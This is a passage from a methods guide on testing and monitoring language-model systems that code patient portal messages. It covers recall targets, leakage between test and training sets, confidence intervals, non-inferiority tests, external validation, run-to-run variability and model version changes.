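It's hard to put a price on a missed patient, so a clinic may prefer to limit misses directly. If it receives 50 messages a month about money problems, a recall of 79% means it misses about ten. To miss no more than two, it needs a recall of 96%, and the number of false alerts at that recall determines how many staff it needs. Messages with the same label also differ in importance. A patient who complains about the price of parking and one who has stopped buying chemotherapy pills might both come under economic stability, so the clinic should read a sample of the missed messages as well as count them.

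### Drafting annotations for human review

When a person checks every annotation, the model's mistakes matter mainly for the work they cause and for the chance that the reviewer overlooks them. The published scores allow a rough estimate of that work. These are the average numbers per message for Qwen2.5-32B on the 260 EPPC test messages, assuming that the reviewer wants to reproduce the reference:

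| What the reviewer must do | Ordinary fine-tuning | EPPC-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct triplet | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Correct the label on a good span | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Delete a triplet with no matching span | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Find and add a missing span | 1.1 | 0.8 |

EPPC-CARE requires a few more deletions but fewer additions. That is probably a good tradeoff, because the reviewer can see an unnecessary triplet on the screen but can find a missing one only by reading the rest of the message carefully.

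The accuracy requirement should therefore be set on span recall. EPPC-CARE's span recall is 87%, so a reviewer who corrected every suggestion perfectly but never added a span would still end up with 87%. If reviewers notice half of the missing spans, the final recall is about 94%. A study that needs 95% would have to start from a span recall of at least 90%, or train its reviewers to notice more than half of the missing spans.

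Whether drafts save time depends on how quickly a reviewer can check them. Suppose writing an annotation from scratch takes 30 seconds and correcting a label takes 20. Coding an average message by hand then takes about 194 seconds, not counting reading time. With EPPC-CARE's drafts, corrections and additions take about 53 seconds, but the reviewer must also check between six and seven suggestions. The draft saves time only if each check takes less than about 21 seconds. A reviewer can probably check the label on a "Thank you" that quickly, but deciding whether a question is a request for approval may take longer.

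Fodeh and colleagues did not test assisted coding in the EPPC-CARE study, and they write that savings in time or effort "cannot yet be assumed". In the small comparison of chart review in inflammatory bowel disease mentioned earlier, clinicians did correct a model's output, but they were extracting facts from records. A reviewer can check a date or a drug against the record, but has no similar source for what a patient meant by a question.

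Review may not bring the annotations closer to the reference either. In the expert study, EPPC-CARE had a triplet F1 of 66% and the expert had 63%. If that expert had reviewed the model's drafts and changed everything they would have coded differently, F1 would have fallen to 63%, because the result would have been the expert's own annotations. If they had accepted every plausible suggestion, F1 would have stayed near 66% and the model's mistakes would have remained.

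The comparison suggested earlier, of coders with and without drafts, could also show how accurate the drafts need to be. The researchers would insert some wrong triplets into the drafts and remove some correct ones, then measure the share of wrong triplets that reviewers accept and the share of removed ones they fail to restore. If reviewers accept 30% of wrong triplets and errors are tolerable in 5% of the study's annotations, no more than about one in six drafted triplets can be wrong. More than one in three of EPPC-CARE's triplets are wrong by the reference standard.

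## Test whether a target has been met

A system's score on a set of test messages only estimates how it would score on other messages of the same kind. If the target is 80%, a system that scores 81% on a small test set might score 76% on a larger one. A fair test uses messages that played no part in building the system, and enough of them to distinguish 81% from 76%.

### Write the plan before running the test

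The team should write its plan before anyone runs the system on the test messages. For a clinic that wants to call patients who can't afford care, the plan might read:

1. The measure is recall for economic stability, counted once per message. Precision must also be at least 50%.
2. The system passes if the lower end of the 95% interval for recall is above 75%.
3. No patient in the test set has a message in the training set.
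4. The team will also report recall separately for insured and uninsured patients.
5. The team will freeze the model, the prompt and the scoring program, then run the test once.

The second rule makes 75% the lowest acceptable recall rather than the recall the team hopes for. A system whose true recall is exactly 75% would pass only about 2.5% of the time, however many messages the team used. If the team is comparing the system with a person, the plan also needs a margin, which is the most by which the system could do worse than the person and still be acceptable.

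Testing once means carrying out the whole plan once. If the model's output varies, the plan can specify three runs and report all of them. It can also allow a rerun after a crash. A disappointing score doesn't justify another run, and if the system is changed because of that score, the team needs new test messages.

### Keep test messages out of development

Leakage occurs when information about the test messages reaches the system during development. It raises the score above what the system would get on new messages.

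The PVminer corpus has about two messages for each of its 571 patients. Fodeh and colleagues split it into training and test sets by message, which they acknowledge may have inflated the scores. A patient's complaint about the cost of test strips may be easier for a model to label if the model was trained on another complaint from the same patient. Under a random 70:30 split, if a test message comes from a patient with two messages, the other message has a 70% chance of being in the training set. If the patient has three messages, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 91%.

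Fodeh and colleagues defend the split by arguing that in practice the system would code new messages from patients already in its training data, and that the right labels depend on what a message says, not on who wrote it. The first argument holds for a study that follows a fixed group of patients, but not for a hospital that trains the system on a few hundred patients and then codes messages from many thousands of others. The second is plausible, but a patient's messages often share content as well as style, since people write repeatedly about the same illness or bill.

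Splitting by patient avoids the problem by keeping all of a patient's messages in the same set. This makes rare labels harder to balance between the two sets, because a patient's messages can't be divided. The team could also measure the leakage directly by training the same model under both kinds of split, which would be quick because an 8B model trains in minutes.

Messages from the same patient or thread could also be in both the EPPC training and test sets. Fodeh and colleagues had coders annotate whole threads, and the EPPC-CARE study describes a stratified split of the messages without mentioning patients or threads. EPPC-CARE also supplies the model with similar training messages, some of which could come from the same thread as the test message. This probably matters little, because the system did almost as well without them, but leakage through training itself would remain.

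Even if developers never train on test messages, they can leak information by adjusting a prompt or rule after seeing test results. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and chance moves each one's test score independently with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Choosing the prompt on a separate validation set removes this bias from the test score. Fodeh and colleagues used a validation set to choose the strength of the extra training term in EPPC-OASIS.

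The rules in the PVminer prompt are a less obvious case. Fodeh and colleagues based them on ambiguities that came up during expert annotation, and the experts annotated the whole corpus, presumably including the messages that later became the test set. A rule for telling greetings from sign-offs would be useful on any message, but one that settles a single odd phrase may help only on the message that prompted it.

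A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, even if nobody deliberately tunes the system to it. The EPPC-OASIS and EPPC-CARE studies use the same 260 test messages, and an error analysis of those messages had already shown that missing annotations were common before EPPC-CARE improved recall. Testing on new messages would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### How many true cases a test needs

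Only messages that contain a label provide evidence about its recall. To estimate a recall $p$ to within $d$ either way, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

true cases. For a recall of 80% and a margin of 5 points, that is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246. The number of messages the coders must read depends on how common the label is:

| Margin around a recall of 80% | True cases | Messages to read if 10% have the label | If 1% have the label |
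|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 620 | 6,200 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 68,300 |

The same formula works for precision if $n$ is the number of labels the system assigned. Showing that recall exceeds a target takes more cases than estimating recall. If a system's true recall is 85%, the team needs about 470 cases for an 80% chance of showing that recall is above 80%.

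The EPPC corpus has far too few examples of its rarest labels for this test. It has 41 annotations for information seeking about social determinants and three for sadness or fear. At those rates, finding 246 cases would require about 5,200 messages for the first label and 71,000 for the second.

About 12 of the 41 annotations would fall in a test set with 30% of the messages. Suppose a system finds nine of them, a recall of 75%. For so few cases, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

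$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.75$, $n = 12$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from 47% to 91%. The system might miss half of such questions or fewer than one in ten. Even if it found all 12, the interval would start at 76%, so a test with 12 cases can't show that recall is above 80%.

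Recall estimates for more common labels can also be uncertain. The fine-tuned 70B model's recall for economic stability was 79%, which means it found 31 of about 39 true cases, judging by the percentages that Fodeh and colleagues report. The 95% interval is 64% to 89%, so the clinic that expected to miss about ten of its 50 monthly messages about money problems might miss from five to 18.

The published "±" figures measure variation between runs, not this uncertainty. The same model's recall for all sub-codes is 80.25% ± 0.27, where 0.27 is the standard deviation over three runs on the same messages. With roughly 870 sub-code labels in the test set, the 95% margin is about 2.6 points even if every label is independent. The model's recall is above 80% on these messages, but the data don't show that it would be on others. The EPPC-OASIS scores also come with standard deviations across training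 runs.

### Unstable scores for rare labels

The clearest example in the PVminer results is the sub-code for a patient approving a decision. In the version that Fodeh and colleagues released in March 2026, the 70B model had an F1 of 0% both with the two-shot prompt and after fine-tuning. In the journal version, its F1 was 21.67% ± 20.21 with the two-shot prompt and 40.00% ± 0.00 after fine-tuning.

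The test set seems to contain only two true cases. The fine-tuned model's precision of 33% and recall of 50% are consistent with one case found, one missed and two false positives. If it had found the other case as well, F1 would have been 67%. The three two-shot runs probably scored 0%, 25% and 40%, since those values give exactly the published mean and standard deviation. The fine-tuned model's standard deviation of zero means only that its three runs gave the same F1. The Wilson interval for a recall of one case in two is 9% to 91%.

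The code for the provider's side of shared decision-making has more cases, but its F1 after fine-tuning still fell from 53% in the March version to 44% in the journal version. Recall fell from 12 of 26 messages in March to an average of 10 of 26 in the later runs. The experimental settings changed between the versions, but a difference of two messages could easily be chance.

A low score for a rare label has several possible explanations. Fodeh and colleagues note that the rarest PVminer sub-codes are also among the hardest, because writers often imply them without a set phrase. More test cases would show whether a low score is real or due to chance, while testing whether the model can learn the label would take more training examples. *PVminerLLM2* targets rare errors of this kind with further training, but a test set with only two cases of a label can't show whether that training helped.

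### Enrich the test set and reweight it

Coders can find more true cases by reading more of the messages that are likely to contain them. The team then weights the results so that the extra messages don't distort the score.

In an invented example, a hospital has 20,000 messages, about 2% of which mention a money problem. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 true cases. Instead, the team runs a broad search for words such as "afford", "bill" and "insurance", which matches 2,000 messages. Coders read 1,000 of the matches and 1,000 of the other 18,000 messages.

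| | Matches the search | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the pool | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Messages the coders read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each message | 2 | 18 |
| True cases among those read | 180 | 2 |
| True cases the system found | 153 | 1 |

The coders now have 182 true cases for the same amount of reading. Each message counts as many times as the number of pool messages it represents, so recall is

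$$\frac{153 \times 2 + 1 \times 18}{180 \times 2 + 2 \times 18} = \frac{324}{396} \approx 82\%$$

Without weights, it would be 154/182, or 85%. The true cases that the search did not return are probably less obvious, such as "I'll have to see about next month", and the weights restore their share of the total.

Recall depends heavily on the two unmatched cases. It would be 86% if the system had found both and 77% if it had missed both. The team could reduce this uncertainty by reading more unmatched messages or widening the search. As in design-based supervised learning, the team can't rely on messages that the system flagged. Precision needs the same weights, because an enriched sample has too high a share of true cases and would make the system's labels look more reliable than they are.

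### Resample messages or patients

The Wilson interval works for a simple proportion, but F1 combines several counts, and errors in one message tend to occur together. The bootstrap deals with both problems by treating the test set as a stand-in for the wider pool of messages. For the 260 EPPC test messages, a program would:

1. draw 260 messages at random, returning each to the set after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all;
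2. add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives in the drawn messages and calculate F1;
3. repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The program should draw whole messages, not single triplets. The test messages have 1,684 reference triplets, about 6.5 each. If a model misunderstands a message, it may get several of them wrong, so the triplets provide less information than 1,684 independent ones would. A common approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent triplets by dividing the total by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of triplets per message and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,684 triplets are equivalent to about 1,090 independent ones, and the margin of error for a recall of 65% grows from 2.3 to 2.8 points.

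For the same reason, if patients have several messages each, the program should draw patients and keep each patient's messages together. It therefore needs a patient identifier, which a team can replace with a random number to protect privacy.

To compare two coders, the program scores both on each sample of messages it draws and records the difference between their scores. Fodeh and colleagues did this for EPPC-CARE and the human expert. A message that is hard for one coder is often hard for the other, and using the same messages for both removes much of that shared variation from the comparison.

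The bootstrap is unreliable for very rare labels because it can only resample the cases already in the test set. If a system found both of the two cases in a test set, recall would be 100% in every draw that included either of them. The bootstrap also leaves out the uncertainty from having only one expert or an imperfect reference standard.

### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

None of the differences in the EPPC-CARE expert comparison is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the model and the expert are equally good. A smaller study would have been even less likely to find a significant difference. With ten messages instead of 100, the interval for codes would have run from about 12 points in the expert's favour to nine in the model's.

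A non-inferiority test asks whether the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. With differences calculated as the model's score minus the expert's, the model passes if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin. These are the results for an illustrative margin of 3 points:

| What must match | 95% interval for the difference | Lower end above −3? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −4.83 to 1.94 | No |
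| Sub-code | −0.18 to 8.48 | Yes |
| Code and sub-code | −1.07 to 8.26 | Yes |
| Span | −2.40 to 1.66 | Yes |
| Triplet | −0.97 to 7.88 | Yes |

By this standard, the model is non-inferior to the expert on every measure except codes. The result for codes is inconclusive, which isn't evidence that the model is inferior. The data also don't show that the model is better than the expert on any measure, because no interval is entirely above zero.

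A larger study could settle both questions. If the differences stayed the same, about 460 messages would be enough to show non-inferiority on codes. Having the expert code all 260 test messages would probably have been enough to show that the model matches the reference better on triplets.

These verdicts need two qualifications. Fodeh and colleagues didn't test for non-inferiority, so nobody fixed the 3-point margin before seeing the data. They also ran the comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, which had the highest triplet F1 of the six models on the full test set, including these 100 messages. Choosing a model partly on the messages used for the comparison favours that model. The effect is probably small, because the next-best model was 0.4 points behind, but choosing on validation messages would have avoided it.

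### Testing many labels at once

The more labels a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. Suppose all 34 EPPC sub-codes have a true recall exactly equal to the target, so that each has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975³⁴, or 58%.

If the system must meet its target on every label in a list, the tests need no correction for multiple testing, because one lucky pass isn't enough. But a good system may still fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing on each of four labels, and the results are independent, it has only a 41% chance of passing on all four. The list should therefore include only labels that matter for the intended use, and each label should have enough cases to give a good system a high chance of passing.

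If the team wants to say which labels passed, it does need a correction. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.025 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.025 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. These are approximate p-values for the five non-inferiority tests, calculated from the published intervals:

| What must match | p-value | Holm cut-off | Result |
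|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-code | 0.0007 | 0.0050 | Pass |
| Triplet | 0.0019 | 0.0063 | Pass |
| Code and sub-code | 0.0030 | 0.0083 | Pass |
| Span | 0.0059 | 0.0125 | Pass |
| Code | 0.18 | 0.0250 | Fail |

The four earlier passes still hold after the correction. It would be simpler to name one main measure in the plan, test only that, and report the other scores with intervals but without judging whether they meet a target. The same applies to subgroups, because a team that compares insured and uninsured patients on 34 sub-codes has 34 more chances to find a difference that isn't there.

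Counting wins can also overstate the evidence. In the EPPC-CARE study, recall was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in all 42 comparisons (six models on seven measures), while precision rose in 15 and fell in 27. But all 42 comparisons use the same 260 messages and many of the measures overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 42 separate tests would.

### What to report

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist of 19 main items and 50 sub-items for medical research. Some items apply only to certain kinds of study. The table compares the checklist with what a reader needs to judge whether a coding system met its target.

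| What to report | Closest TRIPOD-LLM item |
|---|---|
| Measure, target, margin and subgroups, and when the team fixed them | 17, on pre-specified metrics; 14c, on access to the protocol, only for evaluations in healthcare settings |
| Sources and dates of the messages | 5a, 5c |
| Numbers of patients and messages in each set | 16b, 16d |
| Whether any patient is in both the training and test sets | None |
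| Messages used to develop the prompt and rules | 9b |
| Coding instructions, number of coders and their agreement | 8a, 8b |
| Model version, settings and number of runs | 6a, 6c |
| Scoring rules and program | 7c, 14f |
| True cases of each label in the test set | 16d |
| Interval for each score and how the team calculated it | None, though 19b covers statistical uncertainty as a limitation |
| Reason for the sample size, and any sampling weights | None |
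| Number of labels tested and any correction | None |

A study could therefore follow the checklist and still give no interval for a score based on two cases, although readers should at least be able to see from item 16d that there were only two.

A newer checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), has 44 items and places more emphasis on random variation in output and on contamination, meaning that the test data may have been part of the model's original training data. Contamination is unlikely for private portal messages but a real concern for public datasets. Neither checklist is specifically for qualitative research, which includes much communication coding. *COREQ+LLM*, a guideline still in development, is meant to fill that gap, with sections on the people who operate the model, the prompts and the validation.

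Published studies often leave out even basic information. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to the studies it reviewed and found that they often described their data incompletely and omitted details of prompting. A team that wants to use a published score as evidence for its own system may have to ask the researchers how many true cases there were and how they split the patients.

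## Repeat the test in other clinics, patient groups and model versions

A successful test covers only the messages, coders, model and prompt that the team used. When a second clinic adopts the system, several of these may change at once.

| What changes | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and language | More patients write in Spanish, or mix it with English | The model misses familiar requests in unfamiliar words |
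| Specialty | A cancer clinic's system moves to a maternity clinic | New topics and abbreviations cause errors |
| Message style | Patients send very short messages from a phone | The model has less context for each label |
| Label frequency | Money problems occur in 2% of messages instead of 10% | Precision falls even if error rates stay the same |
| Reading of the codebook | New coders file a closing "Thank you" as a sign-off | The score falls although the model's output is the same |
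| Model or prompt | A company replaces the model behind its service | Labels change although the messages have not |

### PVminer's scores by source

In the PVminerLLM study, Fodeh and colleagues report F1 separately for each source of text. The first three columns are for the fine-tuned 70B model, and the last is for the same model with the two-shot prompt.

| Source | Codes | Sub-codes | Spans | Sub-codes, two-shot |
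|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas charitable clinics | 91.28% | 89.67% | 89.30% | 50.88% |
| Yale | 81.95% | 80.06% | 88.63% | 51.96% |
| Surveys | 88.89% | 67.03% | 80.62% | 54.07% |

External validation means testing a system on text from a source that contributed nothing to its development. Fodeh and colleagues pooled all three sources and then split the pool into training and test sets. The model had therefore trained on Texas messages, possibly from the same patients, before it was tested on Texas messages, so these scores can't show that it "generalizes across institutional settings", as they write.

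With two-shot prompting and no fine-tuning, the model did no better on sub-codes in Texas than at Yale. Fine-tuning added 39 points in Texas, 28 at Yale and 13 in the surveys. The high Texas score therefore came from training that included Texas messages, and it is unclear how high it would be without them.

Fodeh and colleagues could use their existing data to test whether a model needs training messages from the place where it will be used. They could train one model on the Yale messages and surveys and test it on the Texas messages. Leaving out Texas reduces the amount of training data, so they should also train a comparison model on a random sample of the same size from all three sources. If the first model did much worse on the Texas messages than the second, the likely reason would be that its training data included no messages from Texas.

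The survey score is probably the least certain of the three. The 3B model scored 72% on survey sub-codes, higher than the 70B model, although it did clearly worse on the other two sources. This reversal could easily be due to chance if the test set contained few survey answers.

EPPCMinerBen, EPPC-OASIS and EPPC-CARE have no second source. In the EPPC-CARE study, Fodeh and colleagues write that generalizability to other institutions, patients, specialties and messaging practices "remains to be established".

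### Scores at new hospitals and on new platforms

Researchers have tested systems trained on other kinds of clinical text with data from new sources. Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, trained a system at one Melbourne hospital and tested it at two others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, sorted patients' online inquiries to a Chinese hospital by purpose, then tested their model on a national consultation website. Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, looked for reasons people with HIV might miss doses. They tested their models on online forums and on messages to a Quebec information service.

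Two other studies used a different hospital or specialty. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* predicted injury codes for trauma patients, and *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) took a model that categorizes passages of clinical notes and moved it to neonatal intensive care.

| Task | Measure | Original source | New source |
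|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm in triage notes | F1 | 82.7% | 82.6% and 77.2% |
| Purpose of patient inquiries | Weighted F1 | 68.0% | 58.2% |
| Barriers to taking HIV drugs | Macro-F1 | 83% | 71% |
| Risk of missing HIV drugs | Macro-F1 | 80% | 57% |
| Injury codes | F1 | 84.3% | 68.0% |
| Passages of clinical notes | Weighted F1 | 94% | 60% |

(Weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 scores in proportion to how common each label is.)

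A loss of 10 points or more is common but not inevitable. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports higher accuracy at a second institution, where the best model gave the exact code for 86% of German tumour diagnoses. The external set was small and covered a narrow clinical area, so it may have been easier.

The HIV study suggests that labels that depend more on judgment lose more accuracy on new sources. Coders agreed less about risk than about barriers (kappa 0.71 versus 0.83), and the risk score fell almost twice as far as the barrier score. When Ma and colleagues asked only whether a sentence mentioned any barrier, F1 fell by just 9 points, from 94% to 85%. Two tasks are little evidence, but EPPC sub-codes also depend on judgment, so a hospital should expect some loss until it has tested the system locally.

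The best model on the original data may not be the best elsewhere. BERT-base, a small older model, had the top barrier score on the original test set, 85%, but scored only 64% on the new sources. Flan-T5-xl, which scored 83% on the original set, had the best score on the new sources. If several models have similar scores, a team that plans to share its system should choose between them by testing them on messages from another clinic.

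### Why a score falls

At Sunshine Hospital, where the self-harm system scored 77.2%, Chen and colleagues also trained its final classifier on local notes. F1 rose only to 78.7%, so unfamiliar text probably explains little of the gap. (The local training set had fewer cases of self-harm, which may have held its score back.)

Local training changed the kind of errors much more than it changed F1. The imported system had a precision of 71% and a recall of 85%, so it would report about 19% too many cases. The locally trained version would report about 4% too few, which is a large improvement for a hospital that tracks the number of self-harm cases.

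Self-harm was also rarer at Sunshine, at 1.06% of notes compared with 1.37% in the original test set. If the system had kept its original error rates, this difference would have lowered precision from 84% to about 80%. The rest of the fall to 71% came from a higher rate of false alarms.

In the Chinese study, Xu and colleagues also tested two prompted models that had not been trained on the hospital's data. Both lost about 20 points on the national website, twice as much as the trained model, so over-reliance on the original hospital's wording can't explain their loss. The new inquiries may have been harder or had a less favourable mix of labels, or the coders may have applied the categories differently.

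Xu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for both sets of inquiries and take it as confirmation that the categories transferred. But agreement within each site can't rule out a difference between sites, because two coders at a new site can agree closely with each other while both reading a definition differently from the original team.

### Have both sites code the same messages

To separate a change in the text from a change in the coding, both teams can label the same sample, for example 100 messages from each clinic in random order. Each team works alone and settles its own disagreements. The researchers then score one set of model output against both teams' labels. Here is an invented result for triplet F1:

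| | First clinic's coders | Second clinic's coders |
|---|---|---|
| First clinic's messages | 64% | 55% |
| Second clinic's messages | 62% | 53% |

Changing only the messages lowered the score by two points, while changing only the coders lowered it by nine. Without the shared sample, the hospital would see only the total fall from 64% to 53% and might conclude that the model can't handle the new messages.

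In this case, the teams should review their disagreements and clarify the codebook before retraining the model. If the second clinic has a good reason for its own convention, it can keep that convention and train the model on its own labels, but it can no longer compare its counts directly with the first clinic's. If the larger loss had come from the messages, the obvious remedy would be to add some of the second clinic's messages to the training set.

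The teams should also score their labels against each other. If coders within each clinic typically reach a pairwise F1 of 75% but coders from different clinics reach only 62%, the clinics are following different conventions. If privacy rules prevent a clinic from sending messages out, the visiting coders can work on its computers, or both teams can code messages without identifying details.

### Patient groups and languages

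Each patient group at a new clinic needs its own score, because unequal recall would bias comparisons between groups. At one of the Texas clinics in the PVminer corpus, 40% of patients are Hispanic, compared with 14% at Yale, but Fodeh and colleagues do not report scores by ethnicity or language. Scores for each source can't replace scores by patient group, because the sources also differ in the kind of text.

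Of the 320 messages to the Quebec service in the HIV study, 313 were in French, and the researchers translated them into English before running the models. The results therefore show how the models handle translated messages, not French ones. Translation could matter even more for EPPC coding, because it removes details that reflect the relationship between patient and clinician, such as the choice between "tu" and "vous".

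Researchers can test some effects of identity by changing only the description of the writer. Ma and colleagues inserted phrases such as "Asian woman" or "Black man" into 837 sentences that mentioned a barrier or risk. Flan-T5-xl changed its barrier label in 19% of them, and about two-thirds of those changes were to "social situation". GPT-4.1 changed its label in 18%, most often to "none", which could leave a patient without help. The rewording itself may have caused some of the changes, so a useful control would be to insert a neutral phrase such as "a person".

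A message's tone can also affect accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with physicians on recommendations about how urgently patients need care. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original text (91.7% compared with 90.5%). When the same information came in a more colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points, and the physicians' fell much less. Qwen2.5-32B, the model behind EPPC-CARE's best result, lost 16 points. Fine-tuning on real messages may reduce this weakness, but no one seems to have tested that for EPPC coding.

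### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same message can receive different labels in different runs, and a steady overall score may hide these changes. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage*, ChatGPT 4o sorted 3,831 referrals three times. Its accuracy stayed between 68% and 72%, but it put only 72% of the referrals in the same category all three times. This inconsistency is tolerable for estimating a percentage but not for deciding which patients to call.

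Fine-tuning can make scores vary much less from run to run. In the PVminerLLM study, the standard deviation of the 3B model's code F1 over three runs was 3.6 points with the two-shot prompt and 0.5 after fine-tuning.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, may make its answers only slightly more consistent. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* ran a GPT model five times on each of 400 cases. The model's answer changed at least once in 16.5% of cases at a temperature of 0.1 and in 15.5% at zero. Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee identical output either, according to *A review for navigating the trade-offs*.

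A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In the same questionnaire study, a Gemini model changed its answer in 1.5% of cases over ten runs, compared with 23.6% for the GPT model, but the macro-F1 of their most frequent answers was almost the same, at 73.9% and 73.4%. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, which tested models on heart tracings, the most consistent model was the least accurate.

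Running a model repeatedly on the same messages reveals only its random errors. Suppose two models each make a yes-or-no decision with an average accuracy of 70%. The first has a 70% chance of being right about each message, independently in each run. The second is always right about the same 70% of messages and always wrong about the rest. A majority vote over five runs raises the first model's accuracy to 84% but leaves the second at 70%. If a model has learned to treat every question about timing a pill as information seeking, it will give Dr. Lee's patient the same wrong label every time.

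Every run of a prompt has the same gaps in its instructions, so repeated runs can't replace a test of several wordings. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) used ten prompts that state the task and list the labels, and ten that leave out the instructions. A team could write ten versions of its own prompt with the same rules and report the range of scores. A fine-tuned model should keep the prompt it was trained with.

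### New model versions

A newer model can do worse with an old prompt. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models ten yes-or-no questions about the clinic notes of 100 lung patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as the three physicians, whose accuracy was 96.2%, but its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was significantly less accurate than the physicians. The researchers had refined the prompts on GPT-4o and ran Claude 3.7 without its extended reasoning, so a different prompt or setting might have closed the gap. A hospital that switches models without revising its prompt or settings would face the same problem.

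Newer models are often better on average. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found higher mean scores for later releases but large differences among models released in the same period. It recommends keeping the model version fixed and retesting before any upgrade.

Users of a company's service cannot always keep the model version fixed. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found different scores for two 2024 releases that were both called Claude 3.5. In the lung study, Chen and colleagues reached the OpenAI services through a hospital gateway that did not show the exact version. A company can also retire a dated version. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* could not include two Claude configurations in a follow-up check because the company had retired them. A hospital can keep a version fixed by storing an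 open-weight model on its own computers.

Before upgrading, the team should run both versions on the same newly coded messages and apply a non-inferiority margin, as it would when comparing the model with an expert. It has to do this while the old version is still available.

### A monitoring routine

Suppose a hospital uses EPPC-CARE and has measured a triplet recall of 65% on its own messages. It could monitor the system as follows:

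1. Save the model, prompt, settings and scoring program, and record every change to them.
2. Each month, draw 100 messages at random from all those the system has coded. Coders label them without seeing its output.
3. Rerun the system each month on a fixed set of old messages. If its labels change by more than they normally do between runs, something in the model or software has changed.
4. If recall on the monthly sample is below 60.4%, code another 100 random messages. If recall is low again, repeat the full test.
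5. Also repeat the full test before using a new model, prompt or codebook, or adding a clinic, specialty or language.

The threshold in the fourth step allows for chance variation. A hundred messages contain about 650 triplets, equivalent to roughly 420 independent ones at the same correlation of 0.1 as before. If the system's true recall is still 65%, its measured recall would fall below 60.4% in about 2.5% of months. This gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm a year, so the hospital codes a second sample before doing anything else.

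The monthly sample would almost certainly detect a fall to 55%, but it would detect a fall to 62% only about a quarter of the time. The hospital can pool several months of samples to detect smaller changes. For rare labels, it has to pool months or enrich the sample, because a behaviour found in 2% of messages would appear only about twice a month.

The way coders apply the codebook can also change over time. The hospital can check this by mixing 20 messages from the original reference standard into each monthly batch without telling the coders which ones. If the coders' labels increasingly differ from the original ones, the team should agree on how to apply the codebook before concluding that the model has become less accurate.

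Without such changes, performance may stay steady for years. At the Melbourne hospital where Chen, Rajaram and colleagues developed the self-harm system, F1 was 82.7% on notes from 2012–2017 and 82.3% on notes from 2018–2022. A full test once a year may therefore be enough for an unaltered system, provided the monthly samples show no problems.
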